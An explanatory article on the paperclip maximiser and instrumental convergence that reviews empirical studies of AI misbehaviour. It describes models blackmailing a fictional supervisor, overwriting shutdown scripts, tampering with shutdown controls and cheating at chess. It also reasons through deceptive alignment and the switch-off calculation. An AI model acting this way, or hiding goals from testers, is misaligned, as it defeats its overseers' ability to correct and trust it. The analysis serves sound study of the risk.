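The question of credit matters mainly because the two men meant different things. In the popular version, a manufacturer tells an AI to make paperclips and the AI takes the instruction literally. Researchers call this an outer alignment failure, meaning that people give the system the wrong goal. Bostrom's account fits this reading fairly well because, although it has no manufacturer, his programmers get the goal wrong. He also warns people to be careful what they wish for from a superintelligence.

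Yudkowsky calls the popular version a Hollywood plot because it needs somebody to be stupid. He told Harris that the people at Google would not build a superintelligence and tell it to make paperclips. He says he came up with the example to answer people who thought humanity had no right to constrain minds greater than its own, since whatever those minds created would be worthwhile. He replied that such a mind might end up with a more or less random goal, best satisfied by tiny molecules shaped like paperclips. Its developers would have intended something quite different but failed because giving a machine a particular goal is technically difficult, which makes this an inner alignment failure. LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)*, the current version of the encyclopedia entry, replaces the paperclips with molecular squiggles and explains that many readers had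 misunderstood the original.

Yudkowsky didn't say in his March 2003 message how the machine acquired its goal, so the message can't confirm that he meant this from the start. But his reading is closer to how developers now build AI, because they train systems rather than write goals into them.

Human evolution is the usual comparison for how training could go wrong like this. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, and a liking for sweet food and sex once helped them do so. But people came to enjoy both for their own sake, and now they drink diet cola and use contraception. A system could similarly learn a goal that earns a high score throughout training but produces unintended behaviour afterwards, as happened with the coin-collecting agent when researchers moved the coin.

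It is less clear that the goal would be as worthless as paperclips. The agent's mistake was still related to coins, and a liking for sugar is related to food. Yudkowsky's argument also requires that the best way to satisfy a slightly wrong goal could be worthless once a machine is powerful enough to rearrange matter as it likes. Diet cola gives this some support, because it satisfies the liking for sugar while providing almost no nourishment. But most people who can afford any amount of diet cola still eat meals, because they have other desires. How well the comparison applies to a trained system depends on whether the system would end up with one goal or many.

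### The robot sent to buy paperclips

Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the story's assumption that someone would give the machine power. Their example is a robot told to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it. Narayanan and Kapoor think that organisations adopt technology in general by giving a system important work only after it has done well at less important work. An over-literal system would therefore fail long before it ran anything important.

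Against the foolish instruction, the objection is very strong. Suppose a system badly misreads one order in twenty. If its mistakes are independent of one another, its chance of getting through a hundred trial tasks without a single bad misreading is

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6%

In practice a few of these failures would be enough for its owners to notice the pattern.

The calculation doesn't apply to a goal that training produced by accident, because such a goal may produce the same behaviour as the intended one in every trial. The coin-collecting agent would have passed any number of tests with the coin in its usual place. Careful testers would expose many wrong goals by varying the conditions as they gradually gave the system more responsibility. But nobody can safely test what a system does when it has enough power to take over, because the test would require giving it that power.

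Narayanan and Kapoor also assume that the serious danger begins when an organisation deploys a system. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were still being tested. The incident partly supports the objection, because people discovered the failure while they could still deal with it, but it also means that tests themselves need safeguards.

### Behaving well in order to pass

A capable system with the wrong goal might also pass the trials deliberately, behaving as intended while it is tested or overseen so that it can pursue another goal later. This is called deceptive alignment. Suppose an attempt to escape human control would succeed one time in a thousand during testing and one time in ten after a wide release, and that the developers would shut the system down after a failed attempt. By waiting, a paperclip maximiser would increase its expected output about a hundredfold,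 with only a short delay. It would therefore buy the paperclips and pay for them, as an honest system would, so its owners could not tell from the errand which kind of system they had.

For this to happen, the system must have a goal that extends beyond the test, recognise that it is being tested, keep up the act every time, and retain its goal through any further training it gets while it waits. If it expected its developers to replace it within months, it might do better to act early despite poor odds of success, which would give people a warning. According to an article in the magazine Skeptic, there will also be warning signs before the "treacherous turn", Bostrom's later name for the moment when a deceptive system stops cooperating, and people will have enough time to intervene. That may be true of the first attempts, made by systems that aren't yet good at deception. But warnings help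 only if developers act on them, and a developer might train away the visible behaviour without removing the goal that caused it.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour. They call deception "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one", and note that checking for it is already a standard part of safety evaluations for powerful models. They also think the defenders have several advantages:

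- Developers can examine a system's internals, which no employer can do with a dishonest employee.
- They can use other AI systems to look for deception, and these improve along with the systems that might deceive.
- Even if a deceptive system got through, it would still face financial controls, safety regulations and computer security that don't depend on its honesty.

These advantages are real, but the first is limited because developers still understand only part of what they see inside a model. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that its value depends on how people design the system and how much they invest in learning to read it. The second depends on the AI doing the checking, which could have the same flaw as the AI it checks. The third probably matters most while AI systems have roughly human abilities.

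Calling something an engineering problem also doesn't show that it is easy or that anyone will solve it in time. Fusion power has been an engineering problem for about seventy years. Engineers usually make progress by watching things fail, and a deceptive system would hide the failures they needed to see. But Narayanan and Kapoor are right to reject the idea that deception would always succeed. The claim that a superintelligence could defeat any method of detection is a prediction about methods nobody has invented yet.

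### Intelligent enough to know what people meant

Pinker calls the paperclip story and others like it "self-refuting" because they require people brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. He says they also require an AI that can work out how to transmute elements and rewire brains but causes havoc through elementary misunderstandings. He argues that interpreting what a speaker means in context and balancing conflicting goals are both part of intelligence, so engineers couldn't build a superintelligence and forget to include either ability.

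His point about testing is much the same as Narayanan and Kapoor's. He supports it with the record of safety engineering. Death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents in advanced societies have fallen by more than 95% since their highs in the first half of the twentieth century, partly because governments and engineers studied accident statistics and changed rules and designs. This is a good argument where accidents are small enough for people to learn from them, but the accident in the paperclip story is too large for that.

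A superintelligence told to "make paperclips" would know that the speaker didn't want to die, which weakens the version of the story in which a foolish instruction causes the disaster. Today's chatbots already handle loosely worded requests fairly well, so a machine that takes its instructions too literally looks less plausible now than it did in 2003. Even then, Bostrom suggested that people could ask a superintelligence to help work out the real intention behind their request, which would reduce the risk from careless wording.

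However, one can understand a wish without wanting to fulfil it. A tax adviser may know what a law was for and still use the loophole. The paperclip machine would likewise know what its makers had meant, but it would use that knowledge only to make more paperclips. Pinker himself separates intelligence from goals when he explains why a clever machine needn't crave power: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." By the same reasoning, a clever machine needn't share its makers' wishes.

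One of Pinker's examples shows the gap in his argument. He mentions an AI that learns about happiness from pictures of smiling faces and then covers the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. That AI has learned to value smiling faces. It hasn't misunderstood an instruction, and it could know that people find the result horrible without having any reason to stop. The science writer Michael Chorost, whom Skeptic quotes, expects that by the time an AI could imagine covering the Earth with solar panels, it would know that doing so was morally wrong. Perhaps it would, but it could know this and still have no reason to refrain.

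This reply shows only that a system could understand what people mean without being motivated to act on it. In practice, understanding and motivation might develop together, since developers reward their systems for responses that people approve of. A system trained this way might come to care about what people mean while learning to work it out, or it might learn only that approval is useful.

### Possible and probable

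In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argues against the assumption that AI systems with harmless goals will be harmless. The paperclip story only has to be coherent to show that this assumption isn't necessarily true. Paperclips make a good counterexample because nobody finds them threatening. If a machine could destroy humanity while making them, developers can't establish that a system is safe by pointing out that its goal sounds innocent. They also have to show that its power is limited, that they can correct it, or that its goal leaves room for everything else people care about.

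The story can't show how likely the outcome is, because it takes its assumptions as given. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a machine with overwhelming power arrives, a 50% chance that such a machine would have an unlimited goal that conflicts with human survival, and a 50% chance that people would then fail to correct it in time. The probability of the outcome is 12.5%. If each chance is 5% instead, the probability is 0.0125%, a thousand times lower. The story is consistent with both estimates. One example with paperclips also doesn't show that other goals would lead to the same conflict. That would take a more general argument about what capable agents need.

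Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and that further research could help to settle the question. They compare it with the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements resolved the uncertainty. Nuclear war isn't speculative in this sense, because everyone knows it could happen and no measurement will reveal whether it will. The distinction is useful, but "speculative" describes the kind of uncertainty, not the size of the risk. A speculative risk can still be large enough to investigate, as YR4's was when astronomers kept observing it at 2%.

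## Why almost any goal might lead to conflict with people

The general argument behind the paperclip story rests on two claims. The first, which Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis, is that a highly capable machine could have almost any goal. The second, which he named the instrumental convergence thesis, is that almost any goal would give the machine reason to do things people would want to stop. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, had already argued for something close to the second claim in 2008.

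Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, defines orthogonality as the claim that an agent of almost any intelligence could, in principle, have "more or less any final goal", meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, so a machine could excel at all three and still care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach. The words "more or less" allow for exceptions. For example, a very simple system couldn't hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

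This is a claim about what is possible, not what is likely. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people defend the modest claim and then write as if they had shown hostile AI to be probable. This criticism is fair, because showing that such an agent could exist doesn't show how likely anyone is to build one.

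An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues because it helps with something else, as people earn money to pay the rent. Bostrom's convergence thesis is that some instrumental goals would help "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. He lists five:

- staying in existence, because an agent can usually do more for its goal if it is still around;
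- keeping its present final goal, as the paperclip maximiser would;
- becoming more intelligent;
- developing better technology;
- acquiring resources.

Omohundro called such goals "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom avoids the word because it suggests an urge, and he points out that most people file a tax return without having a drive to do it. In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a conference talk, Omohundro predicts that unless its designers were very careful, a sufficiently powerful chess robot would copy itself onto other machines, steal resources and resist anyone who tried to unplug it, because it can't win games while it is off.

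### The switch-off calculation

Suppose a machine makes 1,000 paperclips a day, will run for 1,000 days, and has the goal of making as many as it can. There is a 20% chance that its owners will switch it off at the start. If it does nothing about this, the number of paperclips it expects to make is

0.8 × 1,000 × 1,000 = 800,000

If it first spends 10 days making switch-off impossible, and nobody interferes in the meantime, it expects

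990 × 1,000 = 990,000

So the machine blocks its off switch, but only because it can make more paperclips if it keeps running. It needs no instinct for self-preservation, and the same reasoning would apply if it made staples or cancer drugs instead.

The extra output would justify spending up to 200 days on the job. But the example assumes that the attempt is certain to work, and this assumption is much less innocent. Suppose the attempt succeeds with probability *q*, and that after a failure the owners switch the machine off for good. The attempt is then worthwhile only if

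*q* × 990,000 > 800,000, so *q* > 81%

A machine with a 50% chance of successfully disabling its off switch would do better not to try. If its owners were only 1% likely to switch it off, it would gain nothing from trying, even if it were certain to succeed.

Bostrom similarly qualifies his claim about resources. He expects a superintelligence without rivals to seek unlimited resources, because advanced technology would let it acquire more with little effort. An agent without that technology, or with equally strong competitors, might be better off with what it already has. The convergence argument is therefore much stronger for very powerful systems than for current ones.

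### Goals that ask for less

Making the target smaller doesn't necessarily help. Suppose a machine maximises its chance of making just 100,000 paperclips, which is 100 days' work. Its chance of success is 80% if it leaves the switch alone and 100% if it blocks it, so it still gains by blocking it. Bostrom describes a machine with an even more modest goal, making 32 paperclips. Once it had made them, it could keep checking that there were 32 and that each met the specification. Every check would make it slightly more certain, so it would keep acquiring resources for more checks as long as it had no better use for them.

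A machine that accepts any plan with at least a 75% chance of success doesn't need to block the switch, because ignoring the switch already gives it an 80% chance. But blocking the switch also meets its standard, so its choice might depend on which plan it considered first. If the owners became 30% likely to switch it off, ignoring the switch would no longer meet that standard. Such a machine is safer than a maximiser, but its owners couldn't rely on it to leave the switch alone.

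Omohundro thinks that self-improving systems would end up as maximisers anyway, because inconsistent preferences are wasteful. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles for ever. He argues that a system able to rewrite itself would remove such inconsistencies and come to act as if it were maximising a single score. Bostrom is less sure, because an agent that doesn't expect anyone to exploit its inconsistencies loses little by keeping them, and removing them takes effort. Consistency also doesn't limit what the score measures. A machine that cared above all about letting its owners switch it off would be consistent, and it would count blocking the switch as a failure.

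Some goals give a machine good reason not to pursue the means on Bostrom's list. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines an AI that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to improve its mind or stockpile resources would only delay the milk.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Examples can't establish how common each sort of goal is. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to prove a general result in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their model of the world is a finite set of states, with actions that move an agent from one state to another, sometimes with an element of chance. A reward function represents the agent's goal by giving every state a number. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing the actions that collect the most reward.

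An agent at a fork can go left and shut down permanently, or go right and stay in any one of three other states. If it maximizes its average reward over an endless future, it will go to the state with the highest reward. Four different rewards can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of these, so the agent goes right in the other 18. It usually avoids shutdown because it stays on in three of the four states.

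The main theorem extends this reasoning to much more complicated worlds. Roughly, if one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another set, then among the reshuffled versions of any reward function, at least as many favour the larger set as the smaller. The paper applies this to Pac-Man, a video game in which ghosts chase the player. Under most ways of scoring the game's states, the best policy avoids an immediate death, even though few of these scoring systems resemble the game's real one.

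Turner and colleagues define power as how well an agent could do on average across a range of goals. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state can expect 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states can expect 2/3, and one with three can expect 3/4. Power in this sense means having options, and an agent can seek it without harming anyone. For example, a robot that avoids breaking a vase is keeping its options open. Turner and colleagues say they don't yet formally understand when seeking power would take it away from others.

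The theorems assume a finite world that the agent can observe fully, and they apply only to optimal policies. Real systems see only part of their surroundings and rarely behave optimally. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to carry over, but they haven't proved it. The shutdown result also assumes that the agent cares about the distant future. If the agent at the fork cared only about its next step, and both next steps were equally likely to have the higher reward, it would be as likely to go left as right.

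The word "most" also needs care, because the theorems count possible reward functions and developers don't choose among these at random. The paper acknowledges that designers usually try to specify a good one, though it adds that this may be hard. Turner himself argued in a 2022 essay, *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, that training a system with a reward needn't produce a system that seeks that reward. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024) that theorems of this kind don't establish that AI systems would set out to disempower humanity. The theorems do establish that an agent can have reason to avoid shutdown without any humanlike instinct, which answers critics who attribute the whole worry to anthropomorphism.

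### Useful to have, but worth pursuing?

Gallow thinks that Bostrom moves too quickly from the claim that something would be useful to the claim that an agent would pursue it. Gallow would find a billion dollars useful, but he isn't at all likely to try to become a billionaire, because it would take too much time and he might well fail. The 81% threshold in the switch-off example illustrates the same point. Some people reply that a superintelligence would see little drawback to doing anything. Gallow answers that a drawback is just something an agent doesn't want, so they are making an assumption about its desires. His answer seems only partly right, because blocking the switch in the example meant losing 10 days' production, and a more capable machine might block it in one day, whatever it was producing.

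He then asks what a superintelligent machine would do if its desires were drawn at random from all possible desires. He proves that in a single choice between two actions, its desires are equally likely to favour either, even if one is to shut down. When there are three or more actions, the machine is somewhat more likely to choose those with more predictable results. In one illustration with three actions, its chances of choosing each are 38%, 33% and 29%. He finds that over a series of choices, it also tends to preserve its desires and to choose actions that leave it more choices later. He finds no such tendency towards survival, self-improvement, better technology or resources as such, and concludes that the tendencies he does find support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe weakly at best.

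The tendency to keep choices open fits the theorems of Turner and colleagues. Gallow's overall result is more reassuring, partly because he allows machines to have desires about anything, including how they reach their goals. A machine that wanted to calculate digits of pi might dislike interrupting its calculations to seize more computers. If desires were random, such preferences would be as common as any others.

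But developers reward their systems mainly for getting results, so a trained system might care much more about the result than about how it gets there. Random desires are therefore a poor guide to real systems, which weakens both Gallow's reassurance and the case for alarm. Gallow sets the issue aside, but agrees it is fair to think a system trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than something arbitrary.

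*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises a more basic difficulty. Arguments like Bostrom's depend on what it means to "promote" a goal, and the paper doubts that the accounts philosophers have proposed can support the frightening conclusion. For example, blocking the switch raises the chance of success from 80% to 100% for the machine that needs only 75%. This promotes the goal in one sense, but the machine has no need to do it because 80% is already enough.

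### Would an intelligent machine change its mind?

Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that the standard argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. To escape human control, a machine would need general intelligence, meaning the full range of human abilities and more. But orthogonality is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal. People have general intelligence, and they sometimes reflect on their goals and change them. Müller and Cannon see no reason why a more intelligent machine couldn't do the same.

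Müller and Cannon imagine AlphaGo+++, a vastly improved version of the Go program AlphaGo. According to the standard argument, it could realise that it can't win if it is switched off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent to lose. An ordinary Go program considers nothing beyond the board. To think of such things, AlphaGo+++ would have to step back from the game and consider what else was relevant. They think it arbitrary to suppose that a machine could step back that far and yet never realise that some things are more important than winning at Go.

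In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that the machine could consider that thought and reject it. To judge whether another goal is better than its own, it needs a standard, and its present goal is the only one it has. A paperclip maximiser considering whether to preserve ecosystems instead would choose whichever goal would lead to more paperclips, which would nearly always be its present one. It might choose differently if, for example, a stronger AI threatened to destroy every paperclip unless the machine changed its goal, and offered it an enormous heap of paperclips if it did.

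Häggström accepts that Müller and Cannon could be right if there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and knowing them would compel it to act on them. A paperclip maximiser would then act morally instead of maximising paperclips. He is sceptical of this, and adds that people might not be safe even if it were true. If morality required maximising pleasure, the machine might replace people with matter arranged to feel more of it. He also admits that his reply to Müller and Cannon is slightly circular, because it assumes that machines can have stable final goals, which is part of the theory he is defending.

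That assumption is the weak point. People often revise their goals without discovering any moral truth, because they have many aims and only gradually find out which matter most to them. Häggström suggests that a superintelligence would be free of this confusion, but a machine that acquired its goals through training might be just as unclear about them. Müller and Cannon are therefore right that intelligence doesn't guarantee a fixed goal. But the danger remains unless capable machines would revise their goals in people's favour, and Müller and Cannon don't show that they would. They accept that a capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

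### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that a rational agent has to protect its goal. Instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has. An agent that gives up a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to pursue a goal it has. For example, a student who stops wanting to be a doctor and drops out of medical school isn't being instrumentally irrational.

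The argument works for the student, whose goal was about what she herself would do. It is less convincing for someone who wants the world to have more doctors, because she can see when she decides that dropping the goal would lead to fewer of them. One commenter in a LessWrong discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* objected that AI systems will plausibly judge the whole future by their current values, roughly as people do. The paperclip maximiser judges the future this way, so it would refuse to swap its goal for making staples.

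So whether a machine protects its goal depends on what the goal is about. Southan and colleagues are right that rationality alone doesn't require it to. Gallow's result is consistent with theirs, because he finds only that a machine with random desires is more likely to preserve them.

### Goals learned from people

Developers train a language model to predict human writing, then adjust it towards responses that people or other AI systems rate highly. Such a system learns a great deal about what people want, so its goals are unlikely to be as strange as counting sand. In 2012, Bostrom thought it would probably be technically easier to build a superintelligence that cared only about calculating pi than one that valued human welfare. That looks less obvious now, because a model trained on human writing can discuss welfare sensibly almost from the start, although this doesn't mean the model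 values it.

Philosophers disagree about whether AI systems want anything. Gallow asks why a machine couldn't manage someone's finances or direct air traffic without wanting to. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne cite the opposite view, that current language models already have beliefs, desires and intentions. The convergence argument makes a more specific assumption, that the system chooses actions for their consequences, looks far enough ahead for an interruption to matter, and knows that people might interrupt it. Today's chess programs are far stronger than those of 2008, but none resists being closed, so skill alone doesn't produce the behaviour Omohundro predicted.

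AI agents come closer to meeting these conditions. Developers train them to finish tasks that can take hours, and a task is a temporary goal. Müller and Cannon quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that a machine "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead", which also applies to an agent halfway through writing software. An agent could therefore have a reason to avoid interruption without having a permanent goal. That reason would normally disappear when the task ended, so it doesn't by itself explain why an agent would try to take permanent control of anything.

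A system could also learn to resist directly from human writing, which contains many characters who fight to stay alive. If it imitated them, it would behave as Omohundro predicted without working out that survival was useful. But it could also learn from the same writing to respect other people's decisions, and theory can't determine which tendency would be stronger.

A system trained this way may also end up with many aims instead of one. Cappelen and colleagues compare AI systems with states, which usually want power but don't destroy every rival, partly because they may care a little about people elsewhere. An AI with a modest concern for people might want more power without wanting it enough to exterminate anyone. Such concern makes extinction less likely but does less to prevent loss of control, because a system could care about people and still make their decisions for them, as many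 colonial governments have.

### A narrower argument

The orthogonality thesis is right that a highly intelligent machine could have bad goals, so we can't rely on intelligence alone to make a machine good. But it is too strong to say that almost any goal would give a machine an instrumental reason to resist people. A system has such a reason if it cares about results that would come after people stopped it, isn't satisfied with its present chance of success, cares about nothing else that favours letting them intervene, and expects resistance to work without sacrificing too much else it cares about. Cars and power stations meet none of these conditions, but a sufficiently capable AI system would meet all of them with many possible goals.

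Developers can try to train systems to accept correction, but whether a system could resist successfully depends on how capable it is compared with the people and safeguards around it. With the same goal, the machine in the switch-off example would leave the switch alone if it had a 60% chance of blocking it, but would try to block it if the chance were 95%.

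## Whether real AI systems behave this way

People who expect a loss of control make three claims that can be checked against real systems: that capable systems will pursue their goals by means nobody intended, that they will resist correction, and that one of them could escape control for good. There is now plenty of evidence for the first claim and some for the second, but nobody has reported a lasting escape.

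### Winning the wrong way

OpenAI trained the boat-racing agent in 2016 to play a video game called CoastRunners. It rewarded the agent for its score, assuming that a high score meant a good race. Instead of finishing the race, the agent circled in a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing. It caught fire and rammed other boats, yet scored about 20% more than human players on average. This was clearly a case of unintended means only, since the agent did nothing to stop its developers from changing the reward.

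Language models have done similar things. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which models played chess against Stockfish, a very strong chess program. Some models occasionally altered the position on the board in their own favour, especially when the researchers had told them they couldn't win by normal play. This makes the result harder to interpret, because a model might take the remark as a hint to cheat.

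### Blackmail at an imaginary company

Anthropic's 2025 study of "agentic misalignment" tested 16 models from several developers. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes the best-known scenario, in which a model had access to a fictional company's emails. The emails showed that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs, and leading models from other companies also resorted to blackmail in most of their runs.

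A deployed system that used blackmail in this way would be fully resisting correction. But the researchers' scenario left the model few other options, and nearly every detail pointed towards blackmail. Having learned from human writing, the model might have just continued the story in the obvious way. Anthropic also said it knew of no such behaviour in real use.

In the study, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55% of runs where it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was real, compared with 6.5% where it wrote that it was in a test. This is evidence against the idea that it misbehaved because it recognised the scenario as fiction and was playing a part. The evidence isn't conclusive, since a model playing a character in a thriller would also say that the situation was real.

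### Asking a model to stop

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, began publishing results from a simpler test in 2025. It gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would start a script to shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it answered later problems anyway, for instance by overwriting the script. Thorstad reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. Instructing the models to comply with shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

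The high figures partly reflect conflicting instructions, because the models had been told to finish the problems and had no reason to think the shutdown was more important. When researchers at Google DeepMind told three leading models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, the resistance disappeared. The models still did not resist when the researchers told them that the purpose was to wipe them and install a more capable system. If the models had been trying to survive, that information should have increased their resistance.

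Thorstad adds that the test covered a single harmless task and that most of the remaining resistance came from Grok 4. He is right that the test provides little evidence of what a system would do if its actions were leading to a catastrophe. Still, a shutdown command that works only when carefully worded is a weak safeguard, because people may have to give one in a hurry.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models on more varied work. The researchers inserted a request to stop partway through recordings of agents doing software tasks, then observed what the model did next. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or check a digital signature to confirm that its operator sent the request. Testing each model with six wordings of the request, ten points of interruption and 150 tasks gave 63,000 trials in total. The models failed to stop in 0.8% of trials on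 a set of bug fixes, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4% on recordings of real developers' work.

Biyani and colleagues also ran trials in which the model could not check who was asking. In another test, they hid a stop request in a file or search result that the agent read during its work, and the right response was to ignore it. The results for the command-line tasks were as follows.

| Model | Failed to stop, signature available | Failed to stop, no signature | Stopped for a hidden request |
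|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

When stop requests carried no signature, the models that were best at stopping for their operator tended to stop for anyone. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely ignored a real request but obeyed most of the hidden ones, which an attacker could exploit. Fable 5 tended to ignore real requests until it could check the signature. Much of what looks like resistance in such tests may therefore be uncertainty about who gave the instruction.

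Uncertainty can't explain all of the failures. In the trials based on developers' work, 61% of the failures, or roughly 180 trials out of 21,000, came after the model had checked the signature and received confirmation. Across the study, models often gave unfinished work as their reason. For example, Kimi K3, told to stop because it had used 95% of its budget, wrote that it needed to apply the fix quickly before the budget ran out.

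This is a mild version of what the theory of instrumental convergence predicts, since the models kept going to finish a task and not from any general drive to survive. Even when a model ignored the request, the operator could still have ended the program, and the trials didn't measure whether the models would have tried to prevent that.

### Shortcuts at work

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) uses deliberately mundane scenarios. In one, an agent has to finish some analyses before the computer it is running on goes out of service. It can request an extension through the official procedure or tamper with the shutdown controls. Each of the seven tasks has a similar choice and comes in eight versions, which vary factors such as whether anyone is watching and how high the stakes are. A program checks what the agent did, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's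 interpretation of its reasoning.

Ten models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of these cases. They took it in roughly 17% of their runs, while the other eight models averaged about 2%. Two of the eight versions of the test permitted the shortcut, so the 5.1% isn't purely a rate of rule-breaking. Telling the models that success was critical made little difference. Whether they could succeed honestly mattered most. When the researchers blocked the official route, the rate rose by 15.7 percentage points compared with the ordinary version.

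The models seldom broke rules for convenience but did so more often when they would otherwise fail. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues caution that this does not necessarily involve strategic planning against people.

### Does rewarding results produce paperclip maximisers?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it try things and rewarding success. If instrumental convergence applies to language models, it should appear at this stage of training, because the system is learning to get results. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer*, a 2025 paper, tested the idea with InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 tasks on themes such as evading shutdown, self-copying and hiding unwanted behaviour, and used another AI model to judge the answers. The paper reported that models trained by reinforcement learning gave worrying answers more often than models trained mainly on human preferences.

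The models in that comparison also differ in many other ways. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) instead followed one small open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its training. After the model had learned from examples, 19 of its 76 answers showed the behaviour. The number rose to 29 after training on preferences and to 35 early in reinforcement learning, then fell to 9 by the end. A larger version of the model also showed the behaviour less often at the end than at the start.

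The peak is uncertain, because a second AI judge agreed with the first on only 55% of the answers at that point. The two agreed on 88% at the end, so the final decline is more reliable. This decline contradicts the prediction that more training for results always means more power-seeking. However, the training rewarded correct answers to problems that a computer could check, such as maths and coding problems, and InstrumentalEval scores what a model writes, not what it does. The result may therefore not carry over to agents that spend days on a task with access to real tools.

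### Models that recognise a test

All these experiments are less informative if models behave differently when someone is testing them. In 2025 Needham and colleagues showed models transcripts from tests and from real use, and asked which were which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, meaning that if given one transcript of each kind, it would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and people scored 0.92.

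A model that can recognise a test in a transcript may not know when it is being tested itself. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* judges it "weakly implausible" that models up to mid-2025 had real awareness of their own situation. The most careful study it reviewed found evidence against such awareness, and the studies with more positive results couldn't rule out that models were repeating things they had memorised. But a system can behave differently in a test without self-knowledge, as long as it has learned that certain kinds of text call for good behaviour.

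A model that behaves well whenever a scene looks like a test will make the measured rates of bad behaviour too low, and one that plays along with a dramatic plot will make them too high. Biyani and colleagues reduced the problem by building tests from real developers' conversations. Outside judges found these harder to recognise as tests than ones built from standard benchmarks.

### Lessons from the chimpanzees

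Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, compare research on "scheming" AI with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and when she first saw a swan she signed "water bird". Excited researchers collected such anecdotes without asking how often the animals would sign something apt by chance. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every exchange with his chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim.

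Some AI experiments are open to the same objection. In one, researchers told a model to achieve its goal at all costs because "nothing else matters", then showed it that its developers wanted something different and gave it a chance to disable their oversight. Some models did so, which shows that they are capable of it but not that they would do it unprompted. Summerfield and colleagues also object to describing the text a model writes before answering as its thoughts, since there is evidence that this text often leaves out what influenced the answer. They don't dismiss the risk, but they call for control conditions, fewer anecdotes and a clearer account of what would count as scheming.

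The 2026 experiments address several of these criticisms by using matched controls, running thousands of trials and recording the models' actions. The models behaved this way far less often than in the famous demonstrations of 2025, usually in a few per cent of trials, so the sceptics were right that the demonstrations exaggerated how common the behaviour would be. But the rates aren't zero, so a company that runs a million agents will still see many cases.

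*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control* reviews 19 earlier studies and reaches a similar conclusion. It calls loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence points that way but has serious flaws, not that the probability is low. None of the studies closely matched real use. The evidence was weak even though the review chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking results. The review also warns that realistic experiments on the most dangerous abilities may be too risky for responsible researchers to run.

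### The July intrusion

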